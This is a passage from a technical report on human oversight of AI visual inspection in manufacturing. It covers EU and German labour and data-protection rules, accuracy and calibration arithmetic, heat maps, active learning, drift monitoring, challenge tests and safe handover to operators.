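Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Camera B films people, so the rule very likely covers it. Camera A photographs only brackets, but the rule would also cover it if its log recorded which operator confirmed each reject. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

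The same section gives the works council a say in how the employer carries out general safety duties. The council can use this to turn the vague duty to keep equipment safe into a written rule that a trained person tests Camera B every morning before the robot starts. Such an agreement can restore much of what Article 26 would have required.

The employer must also inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council does not have to justify hiring one, and the employer pays. If new technology changes a job so much that workers' skills are no longer enough, the council has a say in introducing training.

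All of this requires a works council, which many smaller German plants lack. There is encouraging but limited evidence that worker participation benefits companies as well as workers. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in which consultation with workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality, but it involved only three firms, all in Germany.

### Software that assigns or monitors work

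From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will apply directly to software that assigns tasks by workers' past speed. Workers will then have a clearer right to a competent overseer for this software than for the camera meant to stop the robot. The employer will have to appoint a competent overseer, perhaps the shift leader, with the authority to change an assignment and enough time to review it. If the software makes or supports decisions about people, the employer must also tell them.

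Article 26 may not apply to older software for years, because the exemption for designs already on the market also covers the employers that use them. The article also covers only AI, and Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some management software falls outside the AI Act's definition. A simple formula that ranks workers by parts per hour may be an example.

Such software is already common. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% said they currently used it to monitor performance.

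People who work through delivery or ride-hailing apps have stronger rights on paper. The Platform Work Directive lets them get human review of significant automated decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive does not cover ordinary factory employees.

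### When the log watches the overseer

Engineers can use the log to see whether operators check Camera A's rejects, but it also shows how often each operator pauses or stops the line. Operators who expect every stop to count against them are likely to stop the line less often, which weakens the oversight the log was meant to support.

A log entry that shows who overrode the camera, even if only by badge number, is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the July amendments to the AI Act do not change. The employer needs a legal basis for the log and can rarely rely on consent, because workers cannot easily refuse their employer. The employer must state the log's purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires, and delete the data when they are no longer needed. An employer that collected override data to check the camera cannot freely reuse them to decide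 bonuses. Operators can ask for a copy of their own entries. Systematic monitoring of staff will usually require a formal assessment of its effects on their privacy.

Article 26 sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law provides otherwise. No such minimum applies to Camera A, so the employer has to choose a retention period and justify it.

The engineer can answer most questions without names. Decision times and corrections for each shift are enough to show whether the check has become a formality, though if only one operator works a shift, naming the shift identifies that person. Names are useful when somebody needs more training, and after an accident they may clear an operator of blame, as a record might have done for Ståhl and Romani's forklift driver. A works agreement could give the engineer weekly totals and allow access to individual entries only after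 an accident, with a member of the works council present.

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can meet every data protection requirement in the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. They cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater strain and exhaustion. The association does not prove that monitoring causes the strain, but it is a good reason to keep oversight logs out of performance reviews. Using AI to rate operators from those logs would itself fall under the rules for high-risk AI used to manage workers.

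### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission intends to address algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act, and set out its plans in a roadmap in December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In July 2026 it began a second round of consultation with unions and employers, with AI at work among five priorities (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, says the consultation ran until 28 September and that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

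As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not adopted the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, gives 15 December as the expected adoption date and describes leaked drafts, which may still change. They would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state. National governments could allow exceptions, and one draft mentions tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. An employer might use such an exception to monitor the alertness of the person overseeing a robot. The draft would also have governments keep algorithmic management proportionate and consult unions and employers.

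ETUC (2026) called for binding legislation in the first round of consultation. According to industriAll Europe, it found the Commission's July ideas too weak, partly because they left open the option of non-legislative measures. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require independent human review, risk assessments before and during use, and the suspension of harmful systems. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. These rights would resemble those in Article 26 but would apply whether or not a system counts as AI or as high-risk.

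The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to any proposal, and member states would then have to pass laws to implement a directive. The deadline for national laws implementing the Platform Work Directive came five years after the Commission proposed it in December 2021.

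## Checking accuracy at the operator's station

An operator who has the time and authority to check Camera A still needs to know what to count. Article 15's duty to declare accuracy does not cover Camera A, so the plant has to ask for accuracy figures in the purchase contract or measure accuracy itself. Most of the arithmetic is simple enough to do at the belt.

### Ten thousand brackets

Suppose Camera A photographs 10,000 brackets a day, on a slower line than the one with 600 rejects an hour. One percent of the brackets are defective. The camera rejects 95% of the defective ones and, by mistake, 2% of the good ones. Somebody who measured every bracket would find this:

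| | Camera rejects | Camera passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (95 + 9,702) / 10,000, or about 98%.
- Recall is the share of defective parts that the camera rejects: 95 / 100, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of rejected parts that really are defective: 95 / 293, or about 32%.
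- The false-reject rate is the share of good parts that the camera rejects: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- The escape rate is the share of passed parts that are defective: 5 / 9,707, or about 0.05%.

Some people use "escape rate" to mean the share of defective parts that get through, which here is 5%, a hundred times higher. A buyer should ask a supplier which meaning it uses.

Camera A's 98% is lower than the 99% of a camera that passes every bracket and sends all 100 defective ones to customers.

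The precision is likely to surprise the operator most. Two of every three brackets in the reject bin are good, although the camera wrongly rejects only one good bracket in fifty. This happens because there are 99 good brackets for every defective one, so even a small share of the good ones outnumbers nearly all of the defective ones. If the plant improves its presses and only 0.1% of the brackets are defective, or ten in 10,000, the camera rejects nine or ten defective brackets and about 200 good ones, and precision falls below 5%. An operator who judged the camera by its reject bin would conclude that it had got worse, although only the share of defective brackets had changed. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) notes that this imbalance grows as manufacturing quality improves, and that it also makes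 tired inspectors more likely to overlook the few defective parts that remain.

The screen should therefore not show accuracy, and the software can't calculate the other four measures from the camera's verdicts alone (293 rejects and 9,707 passes). Somebody has to measure rejected brackets to find the precision, and passed brackets to find the escape rate. A useful display would put the results of both checks next to the day's totals, for example "40 rejects measured, 13 defective" and "300 passed parts measured, 0 defective". Counts are better than percentages here because they also show how little evidence there is.

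### Sampling the brackets that passed

The plant has to schedule the search for escapes, which are defective brackets that passed inspection. The operator takes passed brackets at random, measures them with a gauge and records the result. Usually the sample contains no defective brackets, and the plant then has to work out what that shows about the brackets nobody measured.

If a share p of the passed brackets is defective, the chance that n random brackets include no defective one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

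p ≈ 3 / n

A clean sample of 300 brackets supports the claim that the escape rate is below 1%, and a clean sample of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%.

The first statement is weaker than it sounds, because 1% of all brackets are defective and the escape rate would therefore be 1% even with the camera switched off. Finding 300 clean brackets only just rules out a camera that catches nothing. Finding 3,000 rules out more than about ten escapes a day, so recall is at least about 90%. That is useful, but it requires checking almost a third of a day's production.

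The plant can spread the work over ten days, since ten daily samples of 300 count as one sample of 3,000 if the camera and the parts stay the same. A single day's sample is weak evidence either way, because when Camera A works exactly as specified and lets five defective brackets through, a sample of 300 has about a one in seven chance of containing any of them.

The rule also requires a random sample and a gauge that catches every defect. Brackets from the top of the last crate are not a random sample of the shift. If the check finds only 80% of the defects in the sample, the bound for 300 brackets rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the operator finds one defective bracket among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Drawing a second sample and ignoring the first would make the figure meaningless.

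Recall is much easier to test directly. The operator runs 60 brackets with known cracks past the camera, and if the system rejects all of them, the same rule supports a recall above 95%. Each bracket needs a mark that the camera cannot see, and someone has to check afterward that all 60 have been removed. The test covers only the kinds of cracks the plant has already collected.

Even laboratories have trouble finding enough defects for such tests. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, compared 19 inspection models on pictures of reflective metal parts from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They had 1,360 pictures, of which only 119 showed rejects. They left out one tray, sorted the rest into three groups by colour and split each group for training and testing, which left 17, 10 and 21 defective parts in the three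 test sets. A model that caught all ten in the smallest set would have shown only that it misses fewer than about 26% of defects. (With so few parts the 3/n rule is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

The results also varied between colour groups. Szklarzewski and colleagues scored the models by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged over good and defective parts. One model scored 0.86 on the first colour group and 0.17 on the second, and no model was best on all three groups. A plant that picks a model from a published ranking therefore still has to test it on its own parts.

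### What a score of 0.83 means

Camera A's 0.83 is a probability only if its scores are calibrated, meaning that about 83% of the parts it scores at 0.83 turn out to be defective. Most models don't produce calibrated scores without further adjustment. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) points out that the scores of different models are distributed differently, so the same number can mean different things. An operator who has learned what 0.83 means may have to learn it again after a software update.

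An engineer can repair this after training. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the raw score f into a probability with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

and chooses A and B so that the results fit a set of labelled parts the model has not seen before. The operator's gauge results can then serve as a check. The engineer groups the measured parts by the probability the screen displayed and compares it with the share that was defective. Say 200 parts showed about 10% and 20 of them were defective, which is right. Another 50 showed about 80%, but only 20 of those were defective, which is 40%. The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps weighted by the number of parts:

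(200 × 0 + 50 × 40) / 250 = 8 percentage points

The display is off by 40 points for the parts where the operator would rely on it most, although its average error of eight points looks tolerable. The error for each group is therefore more informative than the average.

Calibration also depends on how common defects are. Suppliers often lack defective examples and may fit their scores on a set in which half the parts are defective. In that set, a part with an 80% chance of being defective has odds of 4 to 1. On a line with one defective bracket for every 99 good ones, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%. A screen showing "80%" on that line would overstate the chance of a defect about twentyfold, even though the supplier had calibrated the score properly on its own data.

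### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Once the scores are probabilities, the plant can calculate where to set the reject threshold. Suppose that scrapping a good bracket costs €2 and that an escape costs €200 in complaints and replacement. For a bracket with probability p of being defective, passing it costs p × 200 on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × 2. Rejecting is cheaper when

p × 200 > (1 − p) × 2, so when p > 2 / (2 + 200), or about 1%.

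In general, the threshold is the cost of a false reject divided by the sum of the two costs. It is 50% only if both errors cost the same. With these costs, the camera should reject a bracket that is 98% likely to be good. A sensible threshold can therefore fill the reject bin with good brackets, and an operator who knows the costs has less reason to distrust the camera when that happens.

The same costs show that accuracy is a poor way to rank the alternatives. Camera A's errors cost 5 × €200 + 198 × €2 = €1,396 a day, while passing everything is more accurate but costs €20,000 a day.

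Besides passing or scrapping a part, the camera can send it to an operator. If a check costs €0.50 and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile whenever passing and scrapping would each have an expected cost above €0.50. The camera therefore passes brackets with less than a 0.25% chance of being defective, scraps those above 75% and sends the rest to the operator. Operators make mistakes, especially when the queue is long, so the range sent to them should be narrower in practice.

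The UK's High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a network of industrial research centres, recommends a version of this for woven composite fabrics, which are used in aircraft, cars and wind turbines. In HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026), testers used measured data to choose a threshold that balances scrap against escapes. The paper advises that an operator review every score close to the threshold, whether above or below. Reviewing both sides is valuable because the operator then checks some passed parts as well as rejects.

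The calculation works when errors only cost money. Where an escape could injure somebody, the plant should first decide how many escapes it can tolerate, then set the threshold to stay below that number and accept the resulting false rejects. In either case, operators should not change the threshold mid-shift to clear a full bin.

### Heat maps as a checking tool

A heat map colours the areas of a picture that contributed most to the score. The method depends on the model. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, measures how strongly each region activates the last image-processing layer of a neural network for a given verdict. PatchCore, another type of model, produces the map as it calculates the score. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a version that divides the picture into 784 patches and compares each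 with a stored collection of patches from good parts. The distance to the most similar stored patches determines each patch's colour, and the largest distance becomes the score.

A PatchCore map therefore shows accurately where a part looks unusual, but the operator has to find out whether the cause is a crack, a drop of oil or a reflection. The operator can check by wiping the marked spot, or turning the bracket slightly, and photographing it again. If the score falls, dirt or light had raised it. If the mark disappears but the score stays high, the map did not show the real reason for the score.

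The fabric system in the Catapult's report used PatchCore, and its testers scored the verdicts and the maps separately, both by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective picture scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect ranking. It does not measure the share of correct verdicts or performance at a particular threshold. The system scored 96% on whole pictures but only about 81% on individual pixels, a measure of whether the map marks the defect itself.

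HVM Catapult concluded that the model might be giving right answers for the wrong reasons, for example by reacting to the background, and recommended that operators check the marked region instead of trusting the verdict. This is reasonable, but it means operators would check doubtful fabrics using the same maps that did poorly in the test. It would be safer for them to look at the whole picture first and then switch on the map.

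A defect map can have a high pixel score and still outline the defect inaccurately. Szklarzewski and colleagues show a metal nut from a public set of test pictures for which the pixel AUROC is 98.9%, but the marked area and the true defect overlap by only 67%, measured as the area they share divided by the area that either covers. Most of such a picture is plainly normal, so a model can score well by ranking those pixels correctly even if it is imprecise at the defect's edge. Inspectors should therefore not use the map to measure the length of a scratch.

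A model can also be unreliable when its map is right, because a map is evidence only about one picture and the conditions in which it was taken. The Catapult's report includes a system that checks whether bolts are in place. The system scored 100% in the explanation test because its maps highlighted the bolts, but its performance dropped by 83% in bright light. In another case in the report, an ultrasound model's explanations matched the echoes of real defects, but the model failed on any composite other than the one in its training data.

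Heat maps help least with escapes, the defective parts that pass inspection. A part passes because no region looked suspicious enough, so the map of a missed crack shows mostly cold colours. If the software rescales the colours for each picture, every part has a red spot, even a perfect one, and operators learn to ignore red. Using the same colour scale for all parts avoids this.

### Pictures for comparison: the STAR experiments

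A simple alternative to heat maps is to show the inspector a similar part that somebody has already judged. Researchers compared the two in STAR, an EU project on AI in manufacturing that ended in December 2023. Its inspection studies are older than the 2026 studies, but they included human participants, which most of the newer ones did not.

The data came from the Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where a machine prints the company's logo on shavers. Prints can be good, double or interrupted. A prototype inspection screen showed people a good print, the print they had to judge and a hint. The hint was a Grad-CAM heat map, an anomaly map from a model that compares the picture with its own reconstruction, or the most similar archived picture with its label. The researchers also added artificial pictures of defects to keep people from getting into the habit of approving everything.

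The similar picture worked best. Rožanec and colleagues report that people took 30% longer per print, but the precision of their labels tripled and the number of defects they missed fell by more than 80%. This may be because a labelled example gives the inspector something to compare, whereas a map only shows where to look. The result is encouraging, but few people took part, and they used a prototype away from the production line. *Enhancing manual revision in manufacturing with AI-based defect hints* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2022) also compared two groups with different skills and education. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, STAR later put its technologies into three industrial pilots, but the report gives no figures for inspection.

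On a fast line, the extra 30% means that an operator who has six seconds per reject would need almost eight, so the plant would have to slow the belt, add a second person or show the comparison only for doubtful parts. In STAR's labelling experiments, people became less accurate the longer they worked, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. They suggest measuring this by mixing in artificial pictures with known answers. The results would show when an inspector needs a break, but would also create another record of individual performance.

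The tool built at Los Alamos is closer to daily use. It replaces a picture viewer and a spreadsheet in which inspectors noted their decisions. Inspectors now see the part next to its heat map, can move the threshold and can accept, reject or redraw each marked region. They confirm the verdict on the whole part separately, which is good design because an inspector may find that a mark is only a reflection and still want to reject the part for a nick elsewhere. When the paper was published, inspectors had started to test the tool, but Szklarzewski and colleagues had not yet measured whether it made inspectors faster or more consistent. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) used pictures of circuit boards to examine the broader question of whether explanations improve people's decisions, which belongs with the evidence on human oversight.

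### Letting the model choose what people label

Every gauge result is also a label the model can learn from. *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) reports that labelling STAR's 3,518 pictures of shaver logos takes close to eight hours of work, and up to 24 with extra steps to improve quality. To make better use of this time, active learning software picks out the pictures on which its scores are least decisive. A person labels them, and an engineer retrains the model on the new labels.

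*Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on those 3,518 pictures. The pictures were divided into ten parts, with five used for training, one for calibration, one for testing and three as a stock of unlabelled pictures. The test was repeated with different divisions and five types of model. When people labelled the least certain pictures first, the average AUROC rose from 0.859 in the first quarter of the labelling to 0.869 in the last. With randomly chosen pictures, it rose from 0.843 to 0.861. Labelling the least certain pictures first therefore helped most at the start, and its lead over random choice had halved by the last quarter.

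In the experiment, the software could also label pictures itself if its calibrated probability reached 95%. This saved 3% to 4% of the labelling, or 15 to 20 minutes in an eight-hour day, and about 97% of the automatic labels were right. No picture qualified when the required probability was 99%, so on these data a plant that wants high certainty still needs people to label nearly everything.

Abbas and colleagues, at Newcastle University, tried a faster way to use an operator's answers. When the operator marks a rejected part as good, the software adds patches from the part's picture to the PatchCore collection, and the correction takes effect at once, without retraining. In a system that started with only ten good samples, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained system. Results improved for 12 of 15 product types and worsened for none. Showing the reviewer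 the least certain errors first made no measurable difference compared with random order, partly because the reviewer got through nearly all of them either way.

This is attractive for a new production line with hardly any data. However, although the corrections reduced false alarms, the equivalent correction for missed defects had almost no effect. The study also involved no operators. The researchers simulated the answers from the known labels of public test pictures, so every answer was right. On a real line, if an operator mistook a cracked bracket for a good one, the camera system would then accept that kind of crack. Abbas and colleagues expect such mistakes to do the most damage when the collection is small. A second person should confirm corrections before they take effect, at least in the first weeks.

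Wrong labels can also enter earlier, in the training data. Researchers at Los Alamos had their models re-examine the supposedly good training pictures and marked for expert review any that at least six models flagged. Training without those pictures improved some models considerably and made others worse. Disagreement between model and label is therefore a good reason to check a part again, but not to delete its picture automatically.

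Active learning can miss errors the model makes confidently, which matters more to Camera A's customers than the modest savings. If the model passes a cracked bracket with a confident score, the software never selects that picture for labelling, so nobody corrects the error and the model may repeat it. Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge this danger. The remedy is to check random samples of passed parts. The plant has to keep these samples separate from the pictures the software selects, which are the hardest cases, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them.

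The plant also needs to keep some parts out of training for use in testing. In the Newcastle experiments, testing the system on pictures the reviewer had already corrected pushed the AUROC towards a perfect 1.0 because the system had memorised them. For the same reason, an operator can't check accuracy by putting a corrected bracket back under Camera A and seeing it pass.

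## Checking robustness when conditions change

Camera A's recall of 95% and false-reject rate of 2% hold for the steel, lamp and lens in use when they were measured. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when such conditions change. Accuracy describes performance on ordinary inputs, and security concerns deliberate manipulation of the system. An oily bracket tests Camera A's robustness, while a bracket painted to fool the camera tests its security. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) makes a similar division when it turns Article 15 into checks. It lists stress tests, drift detection, deliberately injected faults and backup components under resilience, and lists tests against attackers separately.

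### What changes in a factory

Drift is any change in parts, materials, sensors or surroundings that makes a trained model less reliable. It often changes the images the model receives, such as when a new supplier's steel has a duller finish, dust scratches the lens, an electrician fits a whiter lamp, or a new bracket variant has an extra hole. For Camera B, the change may be a worker wearing a reflective rain cape when the training data contains none.

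The correct answer can also change while the pictures stay the same. If a customer tightens the limit on scratches, a bracket that was good in May can be defective in June. This is concept drift, which *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) describes as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts. Software that monitors only the pictures cannot detect it.

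The timing of drift also matters. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. In the bracket plant, drift would be sudden if a new lamp were installed, gradual if a growing share of crates came from the new supplier, incremental as a lens wore, and recurring if afternoon sun fell on the belt.

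When conditions change, different types of model make different errors. Detectors such as PatchCore compare each part with stored examples of good ones, so they tend to reject anything unfamiliar. Rejecting good parts is expensive, but people notice it. Camera A scores parts by their resemblance to known defects, so it may pass a new kind of crack. Camera B may likewise overlook a person who looks unlike anyone in its training data, and nothing on the screen would show the error.

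In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured how badly unfamiliar pictures can affect detectors that compare parts with good examples. They took test pictures of products with missing or wrongly combined parts and randomly darkened them, zoomed out or left them unchanged. The AUROCs of two of the best detectors fell from 97.7% and 96.4% to 68.1% and 62.3%, respectively. Many correct products now received higher anomaly scores than a typical faulty one had in the original pictures.

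Simulated changes may be harsher than real ones. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), PatchCore fell from 91.6% to 74.4% under simulated disturbances such as blur and noise, and another detector fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. On a separate set of pictures in which the light, background or camera angle had really changed, the same two detectors lost only 1.6 and 3.7 points. However, they started at only 71.9% and 80.7% on that set, so the small drops do not make them robust in any useful sense.

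It is also hard to predict which change will do harm. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), two versions of a detector did worse on underexposed pictures, while overexposure made little difference. The bolt camera in HVM Catapult's report, however, lost most of its performance in bright light. An engineer can find out whether dim or bright light affects Camera A more by adjusting the lamp over a tray of measured brackets.

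Much of the loss is repairable. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) asked whether changed conditions destroy the information that separates good parts from defective ones, or only make the stored reference examples out of date. Their detectors, built on four image models, had lost an average of 20 to 45 AUROC points under changed conditions. They kept the models unchanged and rebuilt only the stored reference, using 16 pictures of good parts taken under the new conditions. This recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss.

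They explain this mathematically. A change that affects every picture in the same way, as a new lamp roughly does, only moves the reference. When the disturbance varies from part to part and looks like a defect, as streaks of oil may look like cracks, information is lost and new reference pictures can't recover it.

Sixteen pictures are far too few to reset the threshold, though. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many pictures of good parts a plant needs before it can state a false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. With 150 pictures, the lowest rate it can claim is 1.98%, and to claim 1% it needs 299. This is the 3/n rule again. By Deng's calculation, the lowest rate a plant can claim with 16 pictures is 17%. Recall needs a separate check. In Deng's tests, one detector had an average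 AUROC of 97.4% but caught only 71% of small defects at its threshold, and that share ranged from 46% to 88% depending on which good pictures were used to build and calibrate it.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a number at regular intervals between two limits, which show how far it normally varies by chance. The easiest number to plot for Camera A is the daily count of rejects. On average it rejects 293 of 10,000 brackets, and the standard deviation is

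√(10,000 × 0.0293 × 0.9707) ≈ 17

Limits three standard deviations from the average lie at about 242 and 344. If nothing changes, the count will cross one of them about once a year.

If the false-reject rate rises from 2% to 3%, the expected count rises to 392 and the chart will almost certainly signal on the first day. But if the presses start making twice as many defective brackets, the expected count rises to 386 and the chart signals too, although the camera is working as well as before. The operator has to measure some of the rejected brackets to find out which has happened.

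The chart is much worse at detecting missed defects. If recall falls from 95% to 80%, missed defects rise from 5 to 20 a day, but the expected number of rejects falls only from 293 to 278. Since 278 is well within the limits, the chart would take about two months on average to signal.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does better because it accumulates small differences. Each day, the software calculates

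new average = 0.2 × today's count + 0.8 × previous average

Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limits narrow to about 276 and 310, and the chart would signal the same fall in recall after roughly two weeks. By then, about 200 more defective brackets than usual would have left the plant. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) applies an EWMA chart to features that a neural network extracts from the pictures, to catch small but persistent shifts that part-by-part inspection may overlook.

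Engineers can also chart simple properties of the pictures, such as brightness and sharpness. This can give an earlier warning than charting the model's errors, because errors may increase only after the inputs have changed, and somebody has to find them with a gauge before they can be charted. However, a change in brightness may not affect the model's verdicts. In carpet making, where yarn lots and dye batches keep changing what counts as normal, *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) recommends refreshing the reference pictures on a schedule and investigating any sudden change in the share of carpet that the model flags.

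Monitoring many properties every day produces false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with a reference, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, but on an average of 1.6 days when it had 200. Another method hardly ever raised a false alarm but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced later. The records were census data about people's incomes, so the exact figures will not carry over to brackets, but the dependence on batch size will. A plant that makes 50 units of a product a day should therefore be wary of this index.

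### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Charts follow many parts over time. A detector for unfamiliar inputs, also called an out-of-distribution detector, examines each picture before anyone relies on the verdict. A common version reduces the picture to a list of features x and compares it with the average μ of the training pictures:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. D, the Mahalanobis distance, is large when a picture differs from the average in ways the training pictures rarely did. If brightness is the only feature, with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 4, a picture with a brightness of 132 has a distance of 3.

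The engineer still has to choose the distance at which the software raises a flag. By Deng's calculation, a limit based on 150 ordinary pictures could allow nearly 2% false alarms, or about 200 a day on Camera A's line. To be confident of no more than ten a day, the plant would need about 3,000 ordinary pictures. Deng warns that even this assurance doesn't extend to changed conditions or to similar parts from the same batch.

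In practice, the distances can be too erratic to use. One system in HVM Catapult's report predicts the thickness of battery electrodes from ultrasound. It handled sensor noise well, but its detector for unfamiliar inputs was unstable because the distances varied so much. The testers judged the system robust enough for a prototype but not for production.

The detector may flag an unfamiliar picture that the model judges correctly, such as Camera A's picture of an oily bracket. It is more dangerous when the model misjudges a picture that looks familiar, because the detector would then give no warning. A hairline crack changes so few pixels that the picture as a whole looks ordinary. Likewise, a person in a dark coat on a dark floor may look much like an empty floor, which is the most familiar picture for Camera B. The detector therefore can't replace a test with a dummy in a dark coat.

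### Challenge tests with known defects

A challenge test measures what the charts mostly miss, which is whether the camera still catches defects. It repeats the recall test with known defective brackets on a smaller scale, every shift and among ordinary parts. Suppose the plant uses 20 per shift and raises an alarm at four or more misses. If the camera misses each with probability m, the chance of exactly k misses is

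P(k) = C(20, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k brackets from 20. At 95% recall, m is 0.05, and the chances of zero, one, two and three misses are 35.8%, 37.7%, 18.9% and 6.0%. They add up to 98.4%, so a healthy camera raises a false alarm in about 1.6% of shifts. In a plant with three shifts a day, that is once every three weeks.

If recall has fallen to 80%, the test catches it in about 59% of shifts. The chance that three shifts in a row all miss it is 0.41³, or 7%, so the plant finds out within three shifts with a probability of about 93%. The EWMA chart needed two weeks for the same fall. Other alarm levels give different results:

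| Alarm at | False alarm at 95% recall | Alarm at 90% recall | Alarm at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| 4 or more misses | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 5 or more misses | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |

If the detection rate falls to 90%, twice as many defects escape. A test that raises an alarm at four misses usually needs a week or more of single shifts to reveal the drop. Adding up the misses over several shifts helps reveal it sooner.

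The calculation assumes that each shift's brackets are a new random sample of the defects that occur in production. Few plants have enough defective brackets for that. If the operator uses the same 20 every time, the camera will tend to miss the same ones, so three shifts without a miss are little better evidence than one. A fixed set is still good for detecting change, especially if the software records scores as well as accept or reject decisions. If a bracket's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 over two weeks, the operator can notice the decline while the camera still rejects the bracket.

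Medicine manufacturers have long run such tests because European rules require them to test automated inspection machines with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals. According to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, they typically run the test before and after each batch, and if both results are good, they conclude that the machine worked properly in between. They avoid interrupting the batch partly because a test unit might get mixed up with the product. This reasoning works for a fault that persists, such as a loose cable, but not for recurring drift. A bracket line that fails every afternoon in the sun would still pass tests at six in the morning and ten at night.

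The choice of defects matters just as much. In *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection*, Tobias Posset of Roche Diagnostics explains that routine test sets usually contain obvious defects that the machine should always find, such as missing stoppers. Detecting these shows that the cameras work but gives little information about recall on difficult defects. With artificial defects, a neural network may also learn to recognize the marks left by making them. If the plant saws notches into brackets for both training and testing, Camera A may learn to detect saw marks rather than notches, and the test would not reveal the problem.

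One miss by Camera B should be enough to keep the robot off. But a camera that misses one person in a hundred would still detect a dummy 20 times in a row in 82% of tests, so a morning test with no misses rules out only severe failures.

### Fallback and handover

An alarm is useful only if the plant has already decided what happens next. The system can slow down, hand over to a person or stop, and the right choice depends on which state is safe. If dirt makes Camera B less reliable, slowing the robot gives the camera more time to detect somebody and shortens the arm's stopping distance. If the camera can't see the zone at all, the robot has to stop. Camera A can send doubtful parts to a person. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft European rules for AI in medicine manufacturing, similarly suggests that a model with very low confidence should perhaps report "undecided" instead of a result.

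Handing over everything at once is much riskier. If Camera A's line runs 16 hours a day, it carries about 625 brackets an hour. When the camera fails, an operator who was checking a few doubtful parts has less than six seconds to inspect each bracket, and may not have inspected one without help for months, so the belt has to slow down before the operator takes over.

In process control, the software may also have hidden the problem. Suppose a burner is slowly clogging and the furnace optimiser compensates by opening the gas valve further each day. The temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open. If the optimiser then switches itself off, the operator takes over a furnace with no spare heating capacity and has to find the cause while the temperature falls. An alarm when the valve passed 70% would have given the operator days to react.

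A safer handover begins with an early warning and a display of what has changed. The system holds the process in a safe state until a person confirms taking over, and the valves and motors keep their last safe settings to prevent sudden changes. The most dangerous handover is a silent one, in which the camera stops inspecting parts, the belt keeps moving and the operator assumes that parts without red marks are good.

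### Models that keep learning

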